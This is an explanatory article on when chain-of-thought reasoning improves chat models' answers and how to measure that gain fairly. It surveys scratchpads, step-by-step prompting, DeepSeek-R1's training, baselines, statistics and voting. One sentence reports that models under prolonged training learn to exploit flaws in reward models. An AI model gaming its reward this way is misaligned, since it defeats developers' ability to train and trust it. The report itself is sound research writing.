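# When Reasoning Before the Answer Improves a Chat Model's Answers

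## What it means for a chat model to reason before it answers

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model that people use by exchanging messages with it. It can give a direct answer to a question, with no reasoning text before it, or it can first write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. The reasoning gain is the model's accuracy with a chain of thought minus its accuracy with a direct answer, on the same questions. A model that gets 40% right directly and 55% right after reasoning has a reasoning gain of 15 percentage points. The gain is negative when reasoning lowers accuracy.

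*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between answering directly and reasoning first with a school problem. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have now? When the prompt included another solved problem with only its answer, the model replied 27. When the prompt also showed the working for that solved problem, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

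### Tokens, layers and working memory

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software around the model picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

Nearly all leading chat models are Transformers, a type of neural network that passes the text through the same fixed stack of layers to produce each token, however hard the question. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) suggested that this partly explains why large language models of the time could write working programs but had trouble adding numbers of more than three digits. The models had to produce the sum in a single pass, with no way to use more computation for longer numbers.

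Written steps loosen that limit because every extra token brings another pass through the stack. They also store intermediate results. Within a pass, results travel only from earlier layers to later ones, so a result that emerges near the top comes too late for the lower layers to use. Once the model has written the result down as a token, that token enters at the bottom of the stack on the next pass, and every layer can use it. The written "3" in the apples problem is one such token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the chain of thought as a Transformer's working memory, which any long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through. This is consistent with theoretical results that a Transformer can compute more with a chain of thought than without one.

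Reasoning before the answer may help through the extra computation or through the content it stores. Wei and colleagues tried to separate the two by having models write a row of dots before answering, with as many dots as there were characters in the equation the problem called for. This gave the model extra passes but nothing useful to read back. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, accuracy stayed about the same as for direct answers, both with the dots and when the model wrote its reasoning after the answer. For these models and problems, the content of the steps mattered, and it had to come before the answer. The dots result is weaker evidence than it may seem, though, because nobody had trained the models to use the dots.

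### How a text predictor becomes a chat model

Developers first pretrain a network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but is an awkward assistant, because continuing a web page is a different task from doing what a user wants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) makes this point and describes how OpenAI turned its pretrained model GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

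OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good responses. Researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples, using about 13,000 prompts. This step is called instruction tuning, and it produces an instruction-tuned model. Next, the contractors ranked alternative responses to about 33,000 further prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which response a person would prefer. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning. The chat model wrote responses, the reward model scored them in place of a human judge, and each update made high-scoring responses more likely. The steps from ranking onward are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

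The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion.

This procedure rewards responses that people like. For a question with one right answer, that overlaps imperfectly with being correct, since a rater can miss an error in a fluent reply. The procedure also covers many other kinds of request. Of the requests that Ouyang and colleagues used for the reward model, 45.6% asked the model to generate text, such as a story, and 12.4% were open questions. Most of the early evidence about chains of thought comes instead from school mathematics and logic puzzles.

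### From scratchpads to "Let's think step by step"

Researchers first taught models to reason before answering by giving them examples. Nye and colleagues fine-tuned language models (trained existing ones further) on sums written out the way children do them. For 29 + 57, the model learned to write that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and finally the answer, 86. They called the space for this working a scratchpad. After training on numbers of up to eight digits, models above a certain size could add with the scratchpad, while models trained only on sums and their answers failed at every size tested. On numbers of nine and ten digits, the models without a scratchpad failed completely, while those with one did better the larger they were.

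Most of the scratchpad models' advantage seems to have come from writing the steps while answering, rather than from training on examples that showed the method as well as the result. When the researchers took models trained with the scratchpad and trained them further to answer directly, the earlier training brought no significant benefit.

The gains were smaller on less mechanical tasks. In evaluating polynomials, a model shown four worked examples scored 8.8% when answering directly and 20.1% with a scratchpad, while a fine-tuned model scored 31.8% and 50.7%. In predicting the output of Python programs written by people, the scratchpad initially did worse than direct prediction. With only 374 training tasks, the model got 5.1% of the test tasks right when it traced the program line by line and 10.3% when it answered directly. After the researchers added about 17,000 programs sampled from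 the model itself, tracing rose to 17.3% and direct prediction fell to 5.1%. Written steps help a model only if it can write them correctly. Length is also a constraint. These experiments allowed 512 tokens of output, and a recent survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), notes that a written workspace grows with the computation and can become hard to use reliably over long sequences.

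Wei and colleagues dispensed with the training. For most of their arithmetic tests they put eight solved problems, with the working written out by hand, into the prompt, and a large enough model imitated the pattern on the new question. With PaLM, a Google model of 540 billion parameters, accuracy on GSM8K went from 17.9% to 56.9%. Most models of under 10 billion parameters got worse, because they wrote fluent steps that did not follow from one another. The authors expected a chain of thought to help most under three conditions:

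- the task is hard and needs several steps of reasoning;
- the model is large;
- accuracy with direct answers rises little as models get bigger (a "flat scaling curve").

Their own results fit this. On word problems that took only one or two steps, PaLM already scored 90% or more without reasoning, and reasoning raised its score only slightly.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, also removed the solved examples. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and used a second prompt to get the final answer. Their main model was an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. Its accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. The wording mattered insofar as it got the model to reason. On MultiArith, "Let's think" alone reached 57.5%,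 while "Don't think. Just feel." reached 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%.

The same experiments also showed early signs that reasoning does not always help. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6% with reasoning. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, it appeared to rise from 12.7% to 54.8%. But 12.7% is far below what guessing would give, which suggests that many replies contained no usable answer. When Kojima and colleagues replaced the prompt used to extract the answer with "The answer is", accuracy was 54.3% without reasoning and 52.3% with it. The same change barely affected the MultiArith result, which was 22.7% without reasoning and 79.3% with it.

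### Models trained to reason

Wei and Kojima elicited only prompted reasoning, in which the model writes a chain of thought because something in the prompt calls for one. In 2021, Nye and colleagues had already proposed rewarding a model for correct answers and letting it learn for itself how to use the scratchpad. That became practical on a large scale a few years later. OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025.

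DeepSeek started from a pretrained model without instruction tuning. It used a template to instruct the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, and a program scored each response by fixed rules. A response earned credit if its final answer matched the known result in mathematics or passed a set of tests in code, and further credit if it used the tags properly. The program did not score the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek avoided reward models here because it had observed that a model under prolonged training learns to exploit their flaws.

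The training algorithm then compared each response with the others in its group of $G$ (here 16). If response $i$ received reward $r_i$, its advantage was

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose that 4 of the 16 responses are correct and all 16 use the tags. Each correct response then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the correct responses more likely, including their reasoning, and the wrong ones less likely. Training therefore reinforces habits of reasoning that tend to lead to right answers, even habits a person wouldn't have thought to teach. As training went on, the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote longer and longer responses in which it checked its work and tried other approaches.

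R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. This gain shows the effect of training, not of reasoning before answering, because the template called for reasoning at both the start and end of training. To make R1 a usable assistant, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning, instruction tuning on general requests and a last round of reinforcement learning that used reward models for helpfulness and safety.

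Trained reasoning is a chain of thought that a model has learned to produce in this way. It differs from prompted reasoning in how training shapes it, as well as in strength. When an ordinary chat model reasons because a user asked it to, the reasoning is part of the reply, so RLHF has shaped it to look helpful and harmless. Korbak and colleagues argue that trained reasoning functions more like the network's internal activity, because training shapes it only through its contribution to a highly rewarded final answer.

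Many developers now offer hybrid models, in which a setting switches reasoning on or off while the weights (the trained parameters) stay the same. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the two largest models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family went through two stages of training for reasoning, then two that added the ability to answer without it. For the first stage, the developers excluded problems that an earlier model could solve without a chain of thought. The smaller models, down to 0.6 billion parameters, learned both modes from the large ones, so a model no longer needs to be large to write a trained chain of thought. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that when reasoning is off, the software inserts an empty reasoning block at the start of the reply, and the model has learned to answer immediately after it.

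Such switches make it much easier to measure a reasoning gain, but the result can depend on how reasoning is turned off. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) tested 21 open models that handle text, images and other media, 13 of which had an official reasoning mode. For several of those 13, accuracy on images and video was 2.0 to 6.4 points lower when the mode was left on but the reasoning was left empty than when the official setting was "off". Using the empty-reasoning version as the baseline would therefore overstate what reasoning adds.

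### A better answer and a readable account

People want a chain of thought to improve the answer and to let them read how the model arrived at it. Wei and colleagues listed both among the attractions of their method. They called the chain of thought an "interpretable window" into the model's behaviour, but added that fully describing the computation behind an answer remained an open problem.

In school mathematics, correct answers often come with sound reasoning. When the same researchers read 50 chains of thought that had ended in a correct answer, they found that 48 were logically and mathematically sound and the other two had reached the right number by coincidence. Sound steps still don't prove faithfulness, the degree to which the written reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. A model may need the text to solve a hard problem, but on an easy one it can compute the answer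 within its layers and write plausible steps anyway.

Readable reasoning does not guarantee a better answer either. Kojima and colleagues reproduce a CommonsenseQA question about where one would probably find a well-used toy car. When the model answered directly, it correctly chose "child's room". When it reasoned first, it wrote that a toy car is likely to be in a child's room, that a child's room is likely to be in a house, and that the answer was therefore "house". These steps are easy to follow, but they led to the wrong answer. Conversely, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy in competition mathematics rose fivefold even though its chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

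## How to test whether the reasoning made the difference

To measure how much reasoning helps, a tester gives one model the same questions with reasoning on and off, and compares the scores. Everything else stays fixed, including the weights, the wording of the questions and the marking. Comparing a reasoning model with a different model that answers directly would mix the effect of reasoning with the effects of every other difference in their training.

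Marking needs care because a direct answer may be a single letter, while a chain of thought may mention several candidates before the final answer. A common solution is to ask for the final answer in a fixed format in both modes and have a program read only that. In Kojima and colleagues' StrategyQA test, changing the answer-extraction prompt turned an apparent gain of 42 points into a loss of 2. The tester should count replies with no readable answer separately. A chain of thought that hits the length limit also leaves no answer, so the limit has to be high enough for the model to finish.

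### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions in both modes, with these invented results:

| | Right after reasoning | Wrong after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right when answering directly | 670 | 30 |
| Wrong when answering directly | 60 | 240 |

Reasoning corrects 60 answers and breaks 30, so accuracy rises from 70% to 73%, a gain of 3 points. To see whether chance could explain this, McNemar's test looks only at the 90 questions where the modes disagree. If reasoning had no effect, each of those 90 would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. With $b$ corrected answers, $c$ broken ones and $n$ questions, the standard error of the gain (its typical size by chance alone) would be

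$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{60+30}}{1000} \approx 0.0095$$

or about 0.95 points. The observed gain is a little over three times that. Chance would produce a gap this large, in one direction or the other, only about twice in a thousand tests.

A tester who had only the two totals, 70% and 73%, would have to treat them as independent results. The standard error would then be about 2 points, and the gain would look like it could easily be luck. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends using question-by-question differences to compare two models, and the same reasoning applies to two modes of one model. Even with pairing, the same proportions on 100 questions would give a standard error of 3 points, as large as the gain.

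### Several answers to each question

Chat models usually pick tokens partly at random, so a second run gives somewhat different answers. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, points out that one model tested twice can differ from itself by more than the published gap between two models. The tester can reduce this noise by sampling several answers to each question in each mode. For question $i$, let $d_i$ be the share of right answers with reasoning minus the share without. The gain is the average of the $d_i$, and its standard error is

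$$\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the $d_i$. Here $n$ is still the number of questions. Ten answers to each of 100 questions are not 1,000 independent results, and a tester who treats them as such will be too confident. According to *evalci*, standard errors that account for repeated sampling can be more than three times the usual ones.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error of a paired comparison on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, at about 4 points, and averaging over repeated answers reduces it to 1 or 2. Sampling more answers per problem can't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 164 problems.

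Two further practices come from *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). The first is a null test, which compares two batches of answers from the same model in the same mode. The true difference is zero, so a procedure that keeps finding one is faulty. The second is to decide in advance how small a difference counts as none. Without this margin, people tend to read "no significant gain" as "no gain", even though a measured gain of half a point with a standard error of 2 points is compatible with a true gain of 4 points.

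### What counts as the model's ordinary answer

Getting a baseline without reasoning is harder than doing the statistics, because many chat models reason without being asked.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?*, ran into this soon after ChatGPT appeared. They tried three ways of asking. In the first, they put words such as "the answer is" straight after the question, which pushed the model to answer at once. In the second, they gave the question alone, let the model write what it liked, and then asked for the final answer. The third was the same as the second with "Let's think step by step" added. These are some of ChatGPT's results, as percentages of questions answered correctly:

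| Task | Pushed to answer at once | Question alone | "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 44.0 | 75.8 | 74.4 |
| MultiArith (multi-step arithmetic) | 79.0 | 91.8 | 96.0 |
| Joining the last letters of words | 1.0 | 2.6 | 70.4 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 30.7 | 27.7 | 58.9 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 74.0 | 73.2 | 68.3 |

On GSM8K, the reasoning gain is 30.4 points against the first baseline and −1.4 against the second. ChatGPT wrote out its working even when given the question alone, so the instruction to reason added nothing, and the second figure doesn't show that reasoning was useless. On the letter and object tasks, the model didn't write out its working without the instruction, and adding it made a large difference.

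Chen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on arithmetic problems together with instructions to reason, and that the model had memorised the habit of reasoning through them. This is plausible, but they couldn't check it because OpenAI had not released the training data. Memorisation could also distort the comparison in another way. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) notes that a model that has seen a test's answers can reproduce them directly, which would make reasoning appear to help less than it otherwise would.

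Asking a model for only the answer doesn't always stop it from writing out its reasoning. *Thinking LLMs* (2024) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on GSM8K. By default, the model wrote out its reasoning and got 79.2% right. Adding the instruction "Output only the number answer" lowered accuracy to 69.7%, which was still surprisingly high. The model's replies still included sums, such as 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 followed by 9 × 2 = 18. The 9.5-point difference is therefore between longer and shorter working, and a true direct answer would probably have scored lower.

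### The Wharton study

The choice of baseline is also central to a study from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at the level of a doctoral student. They put each question to eight models under three conditions:

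- **Direct:** the prompt told the model to answer without any explanation or thinking.
- **Step by step:** the prompt added "Think step by step."
- **Default:** the prompt added nothing, and the researchers also dropped their instruction about the format of the answer.

Each model answered each question 25 times per condition, so the researchers could report both average accuracy and how many questions a model got right every time, at least 90% of the time, or in a majority of attempts.

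Five of the models had no built-in reasoning. Reasoning step by step instead of answering directly generally improved their average accuracy, by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o-mini's 4.4-point gain was not statistically significant. When the researchers counted a question as correct only if the model got it right all 25 times, Sonnet still improved, by 10.1 points, and GPT-4o showed no significant change. The other three did worse, and Gemini 1.5 Pro fell by 17.2 points.

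Average accuracy can rise while consistency falls. Suppose a model answers two questions 25 times each. Answering directly, it gets the easy one right all 25 times and the hard one 5 times. With reasoning, it gets the easy one right 23 times and the hard one 20 times. Average accuracy rises from 60% to 86%, but the number of questions it always gets right falls from one to zero. Someone who can check the answers, or ask several times, will care mostly about the average. The loss on easy questions may matter more if the model must be right on every run.

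These gains are all relative to a model told not to reason. Meincke and colleagues found that many of the models reasoned a little by default, and they write in their abstract that asking those models to reason "had little impact". The default condition also differed from the others in its format instruction, which makes this comparison slightly less clear. Still, the result fits what Chen and colleagues saw with ChatGPT on arithmetic. Much of the apparent benefit of "think step by step" came from comparing it with a prompt that suppressed the model's usual reasoning.

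The other three models had built-in reasoning. With the step-by-step prompt, average accuracy rose 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, but fell 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The share of questions Gemini answered correctly every time also fell, by 13.1 points. A sentence in the prompt is unlikely to stop a model from using reasoning that its developers trained into it, so these changes mostly show the effect of asking for reasoning from a model that already reasons, not the effect of reasoning itself.

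Step-by-step requests took 35% to 600% longer than direct ones (about 5 to 15 extra seconds) for the models without built-in reasoning, and 20% to 80% longer (10 to 20 extra seconds) for the reasoning models.

The right baseline depends on the decision. To decide whether to add "think step by step" to a prompt, someone should compare it with the same prompt without the phrase. Deciding whether to use reasoning at all requires a baseline in which the model answers with no reasoning first. A published gain is hard to interpret without knowing which baseline the researchers used.

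### Switching reasoning off

Three papers from 2026 show that the "off" setting of a hybrid model often removes the separate block of reasoning but leaves a good deal of reasoning in the reply, so comparing answers with the setting on and off may not isolate the effect of reasoning.

Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested six models, among them DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and three sizes of Qwen3. They used two sets of yes-or-no questions, two of multiple-choice questions and two of open-ended mathematics problems. A second model, GPT-5.5, read any text that came before the answer and decided whether it contained an actual step of inference, as opposed to a restatement of the question or a phrase such as "The answer is". Five people labelled a sample of 600 replies and agreed with GPT-5.5 98.8% of the time on average. The researchers first turned reasoning off, then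 also told the models to give the answer "directly without any reasoning". The share of replies that still contained visible reasoning was:

| | Yes or no | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 5.15% | 45.57% | 99.69% |
| Reasoning off, with the strict instruction | 0.12% | 5.39% | 62.00% |

So nearly every reply to a mathematics problem contained reasoning even with the setting off. Comparing replies to such problems with the setting on and off therefore measures the value of more reasoning, and probably understates the value of reasoning compared with none.

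Part of the reason seems to be the form of the question, since it is easier to answer at once when the question already supplies a possible answer. Lei and colleagues took multiple-choice questions with numerical answers and rewrote them in two ways, as yes-or-no questions that proposed an answer for the model to confirm and as open-ended questions with no options. With reasoning off, Qwen3-32B wrote visible reasoning in 36.9% of replies to the yes-or-no version, 87.0% to the original and 90.1% to the open-ended version.

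The strict instruction had little effect on accuracy for yes-or-no questions but lowered it by about 15 points on average for the open-ended problems. This is some evidence that the leftover reasoning had been improving the answers.

The researchers also tried a stronger method. They wrote the start of the reply themselves ("The answer is", followed by an open box) and had the model continue from there. Across four models, accuracy on open-ended problems fell from 83.8% with reasoning merely off to 32.8%. Not all of this 51-point drop came from losing the reasoning. On yes-or-no questions, where the strict instruction had already removed almost all visible reasoning without reducing accuracy, the forced opening still lowered accuracy by 9 points. Models sometimes left the box empty, reasoned inside it, or gave a wrong answer and then corrected it, and the marking counted only the first box.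 A baseline can therefore overstate the benefit of reasoning as well as understate it.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Path-Lock Expert* that Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 16,466 tokens per answer on the 2024 AIME problems with reasoning on and 12,506 with it off. Words such as "wait" and "hmm", which often mark a model checking itself, fell from 98 per answer to 0.17. A tester who searched only for those words would have missed how long the replies still were and concluded that the switch had turned reasoning off.

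They argue that the two modes interfere because they share the same parameters. Their remedy gives each layer two copies of its feed-forward block (the part that processes each token separately), one for each mode, and leaves the rest shared. They trained this split version and an ordinary one from the same starting model on the same 54,000 examples, half with long reasoning and half with direct answers. With reasoning off, the ordinary version got 35.3% of the AIME problems right in 8,665 tokens, and the split version got 44.7% right in 4,101. With reasoning on, the two were nearly equal, at 60.0% and 61.3%. Reasoning therefore added about 25 points for the ordinary version and 17 for the split version, almost entirely because the split version did better with reasoning off. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a difference of 9 points is about three problems, and the exact sizes of these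 differences are uncertain.

Later training can also bring reasoning back into the direct mode. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics with reasoning switched off, using the same kind of reinforcement learning as DeepSeek-R1. They tested the models on 90 AIME problems from three years. With reasoning still off, the 8-billion-parameter model went from 17% to 43% correct. Its replies also grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and words such as "wait" rose from 1.3 to 13 per reply. Before this training, the same model scored 74% with reasoning on.

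The model could have learned a new way of solving problems that merely looked like its old reasoning. To check, the researchers found a small set of directions in the network's internal activity that distinguish the two modes. As the trained model wrote its replies, they replaced its activity along those directions with the original model's. Accuracy fell from 41.1% to 24.4%, close to the original model's 18.9%, so the swap removed 75% of the improvement. Swapping the same number of directions, chosen because activity varied most along them, removed 22%. The reverse swap, from the trained model into the original, transferred half of the improvement. This is good evidence that much of the training brought back reasoning the model already had.

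This training complicates measuring a reasoning gain. The model's direct mode scored 57 points below the original reasoning mode before the training and 31 points below it afterwards, although reasoning had become no less useful. Small tests are also noisy. In the same study, the original model with reasoning off scored 17% in one measurement and 18.9% in another, each based on two answers to each of the 90 problems.

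Researchers can check whether a model reasoned in the "off" condition by reading its replies. A report of a reasoning gain should give the average length of those replies and the share that contain a step of working. Even then, some reasoning may be hidden. For Gemini-3-Flash, one of the models in Lei and colleagues' study, the lowest setting was "minimal" rather than "off".

### Spending the same computation on a vote

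A chain of thought also uses more computation than a direct answer. If the chain takes 500 tokens and a direct answer takes 10, the model could generate about 50 direct answers with the same number of tokens. A vote among those 50 might have done as well.

Voting is best known from self-consistency, a method that applies it to chains of thought. The model samples several chains for the same question, and a program discards the reasoning and selects the most common final answer. This tends to work because different lines of sound reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistakes often lead to different ones. Voting can also be applied to direct answers.

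Voting makes the model's most common answer more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is correct, so it helps on some questions and hurts on others. Suppose a question has two options and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. The majority of 5 answers will be right about 68% of the time, and the majority of 51 about 93%. But if the model picks the right option only 40% of the time, the same votes will be right about 32% and 7% of the time.

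A vote among direct answers is therefore a serious alternative to reasoning where those answers are mostly right but erratic. It is a poor one where the task needs a series of dependent steps that the model can't complete in one pass. When ChatGPT had to join the last letters of words without writing out any steps, it was right 1% of the time, so a vote would rarely select the right answer. To keep the comparison fair, a tester can also take a vote among chains of thought. The most informative test gives both modes the same budget, at several sizes. Tokens are only one way to set the budget, and time is another. Direct answers can be generated in parallel, whereas a chain of thought has to be generated one token after another, so a vote among direct answers is usually quicker for the same number of tokens.

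### When another model does the marking

A request for advice or a story has no single correct answer, so researchers usually have another model judge which of two replies is better, and report how often replies written with and without reasoning win. Some of these judges favour longer replies regardless of quality. If reasoning changes the length of a reply, the reply can win or lose because of its length rather than its quality.

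A judge's preference for longer replies could bias the comparison for or against reasoning. In *Thinking LLMs*, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies averaged 2,878 characters when it answered directly. When the prompt asked it to write out its thoughts first, its replies averaged 1,717 or 1,300 characters, depending on the prompt and not counting the thoughts. A judge that preferred longer replies would have scored the replies written after reasoning too low.

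The same researchers used judges to train models, and found that after a single round without any correction the average reply from a directly answering model had grown by about 15%. They corrected for this by subtracting a penalty from each score. For each prompt, they took a set of replies and expressed both the judge's score $s$ and the length $l$ in standard deviations from the average of that set. The corrected score was

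$$N(s) - \rho\,N(l)$$

where $N$ stands for that rescaling and $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty, usually between 0 and 0.5. At 0.5, a reply that scores one standard deviation above average but is also two standard deviations longer ends up at zero, no better than an average reply. For their final tests they used AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests whose win rates include a correction for length.

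They also showed the judge only the reply, without the reasoning before it. This keeps a long or impressive chain of thought from influencing the verdict, so the test measures whether the reader gets a better answer. Judges can favour whichever reply comes first, so the researchers put the two in random order.

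## Mathematics, logic and code, where the gain is largest

Asking a model to reason before it answers raises accuracy a great deal in mathematics and formal logic, but only a little on most other questions with a fixed answer. The broadest evidence, all of it on prompted reasoning, comes from *To CoT or not to CoT?*, for which Sprague, Yin and colleagues gathered other researchers' results and ran their own tests.

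They began with 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning and language processing. Of these, 516 mentioned chains of thought at least twice, and 110 compared reasoning with direct answers on the same model and dataset, giving 1,218 comparisons. When a paper had tried several prompts, they used the best one for reasoning and the best one for direct answers, so that a badly worded prompt would not decide the result.

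The average gain from reasoning was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. Symbolic tasks are those a program could solve by manipulating symbols, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a network. Across all the other categories, average accuracy was 56.8% with reasoning and 56.1% without. The researchers don't count that small difference as an advantage of reasoning, because the chains of thought used more computation.

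Some tasks outside the three groups also gained a lot, but many of them contained hidden arithmetic or logic. A navigation task, for example, amounted to counting steps. In another task, the model had to judge the morality of two separate scenarios and combine the verdicts into one answer. The researchers classed writing code as text generation, so the 14.2-point gain for symbolic tasks doesn't include it.

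### Fourteen models on 20 datasets

For their own tests, Sprague and colleagues ran 14 models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 20 datasets. The direct prompt told the model to give its answer immediately, and the researchers checked that the answer did come early in the reply. This baseline is therefore closer to a true direct answer than simply leaving out "think step by step". Average accuracy across the models, in percent, was:

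| Kind of task | Direct answer | With reasoning | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 |
| Symbolic tasks and formal logic | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 |
| "Soft" reasoning in everyday language | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 |
| Common sense | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 |

Reasoning before the answer helps only if the model can do the steps. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it raised GPT-4o's score from 35.2% to 73.3%, but Llama 2 7B's only from 4.0% to 4.2%. Changing the wording of the reasoning prompt or adding solved examples made little difference to which tasks gained.

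The mathematics average probably understates the gain on mathematics problems, because it includes GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. All 14 models scored between 18% and 28% on GPQA in both modes, about what they would get by guessing among four options. This is odd, because Meincke and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 11.7 points on a subset of the same questions.

Tasks that mix formal rules with everyday judgement had intermediate gains. In one set of murder mysteries, the culprit is the suspect with a motive, the means and an opportunity, but the model has to work out from a story who had all three. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 87.6% with reasoning. MuSiQue, whose questions require a model to connect several facts, showed no overall gain, so a task that needs several steps does not necessarily benefit from reasoning. The researchers suggest that reasoning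 adds little when each step is easy.

They also checked whether the small gains in the last three rows of the table could be due to chance. Testing 14 models on 13 datasets gave 182 comparisons, so they set a strict threshold for significance. Reasoning gave a significant gain in 59 of them. Of these, 26 were on MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams covering many academic subjects.

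Those exams include mathematics, so the researchers split the questions by whether the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign. Questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain on MMLU. On the rest, direct answers were almost as accurate as those given after reasoning. The equals sign is a useful but rough guide, because it sometimes appears only once the model has started calculating. Among the questions without mathematics, the researchers found no feature that predicted when reasoning would help. The rule also comes from multiple-choice questions, and recalling a fact without options can work differently.

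The researchers also tried one test with free-form answers, BiGGen Bench, which includes mathematics and planning. They had each model plan its response before writing it, and showed a judge only the response. Averaged over the 14 models, the share of responses that scored at least 4 out of 5 rose from 71.5% to 72.3%. Individual models varied much more, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet gaining 12.1 points and Qwen 2 7B losing 23.7. The small average gain could mean that reasoning helps less with free-form answers. It could also be small because a direct free-form answer can already contain working, or because a short plan may be less effective than a full chain of thought.

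### Making a plan and carrying it out

Solving a word problem takes two steps: deciding what to calculate and then calculating it. Sprague and colleagues tested which step a chain of thought improves. In one of their problems, Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly says Courtney overstated the number by 20%. The first step is to write the equation $1.2n = 48$, where $n$ is the number of people according to Kelly, and the second is to solve it, which gives $n = 40$.

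The researchers had models write plans as Python programs for mathematics and as logical formulas for logic puzzles. The model then either answered straight from its plan or worked through the plan step by step. In a third version, an external program carried out the plan, using a Python interpreter for mathematics and an automated theorem prover for logic.

On many of the datasets, having a plan accounted for only a small part of the gain. Most of the gain came from carrying out the plan in writing, especially where there was a lot of arithmetic. The external programs did better than written reasoning in most cases, even though the researchers marked a mathematics problem wrong whenever Python could not run the plan. They call a chain of thought a "poor (but universal) approximation" to such solvers. If a chat model can run code, it is therefore useful to compare written reasoning for a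 calculation with a program as well as with a direct answer.

### Why writing down the state helps

Suppose a ball is under the left cup in a row of three. Someone swaps the left and middle cups, then the middle and right, then the left and right, then the left and middle again. The ball moves to the middle, to the right, to the left, and back to the middle. A model that writes down the ball's position after each swap can work out the next position from just the latest one and the next swap, so even in a sequence of a thousand swaps, the last step is no harder than the first.

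A model that answers directly has to work out the final position from the list of swaps within a fixed number of layers. It could combine neighbouring swaps into pairs in one stage, combine the pairs into fours in the next, and so on, which would handle 1,000 swaps in about 10 stages instead of 1,000. But the number of stages still grows with the list, so a long enough list would need more stages than the model's layers can carry out.

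The three-cup example is only an illustration, because shortcuts exist when there are so few objects. For five objects, most theorists believe no shortcut fits into a fixed number of layers, although nobody has proved this for every kind of network.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a Transformer's abilities depend on the number of tokens it writes before answering. They compare that number with $n$, the length of the input:

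| Tokens written before the answer | What the Transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a highly parallel circuit of fixed depth can solve (a class called TC⁰) |
| About $\log n$ (10 for an input of 1,000 tokens) | At most slightly more |
| In proportion to $n$ | Anything that only requires updating one of a fixed number of states, such as the position of the ball |
| A polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time (a class called P) |

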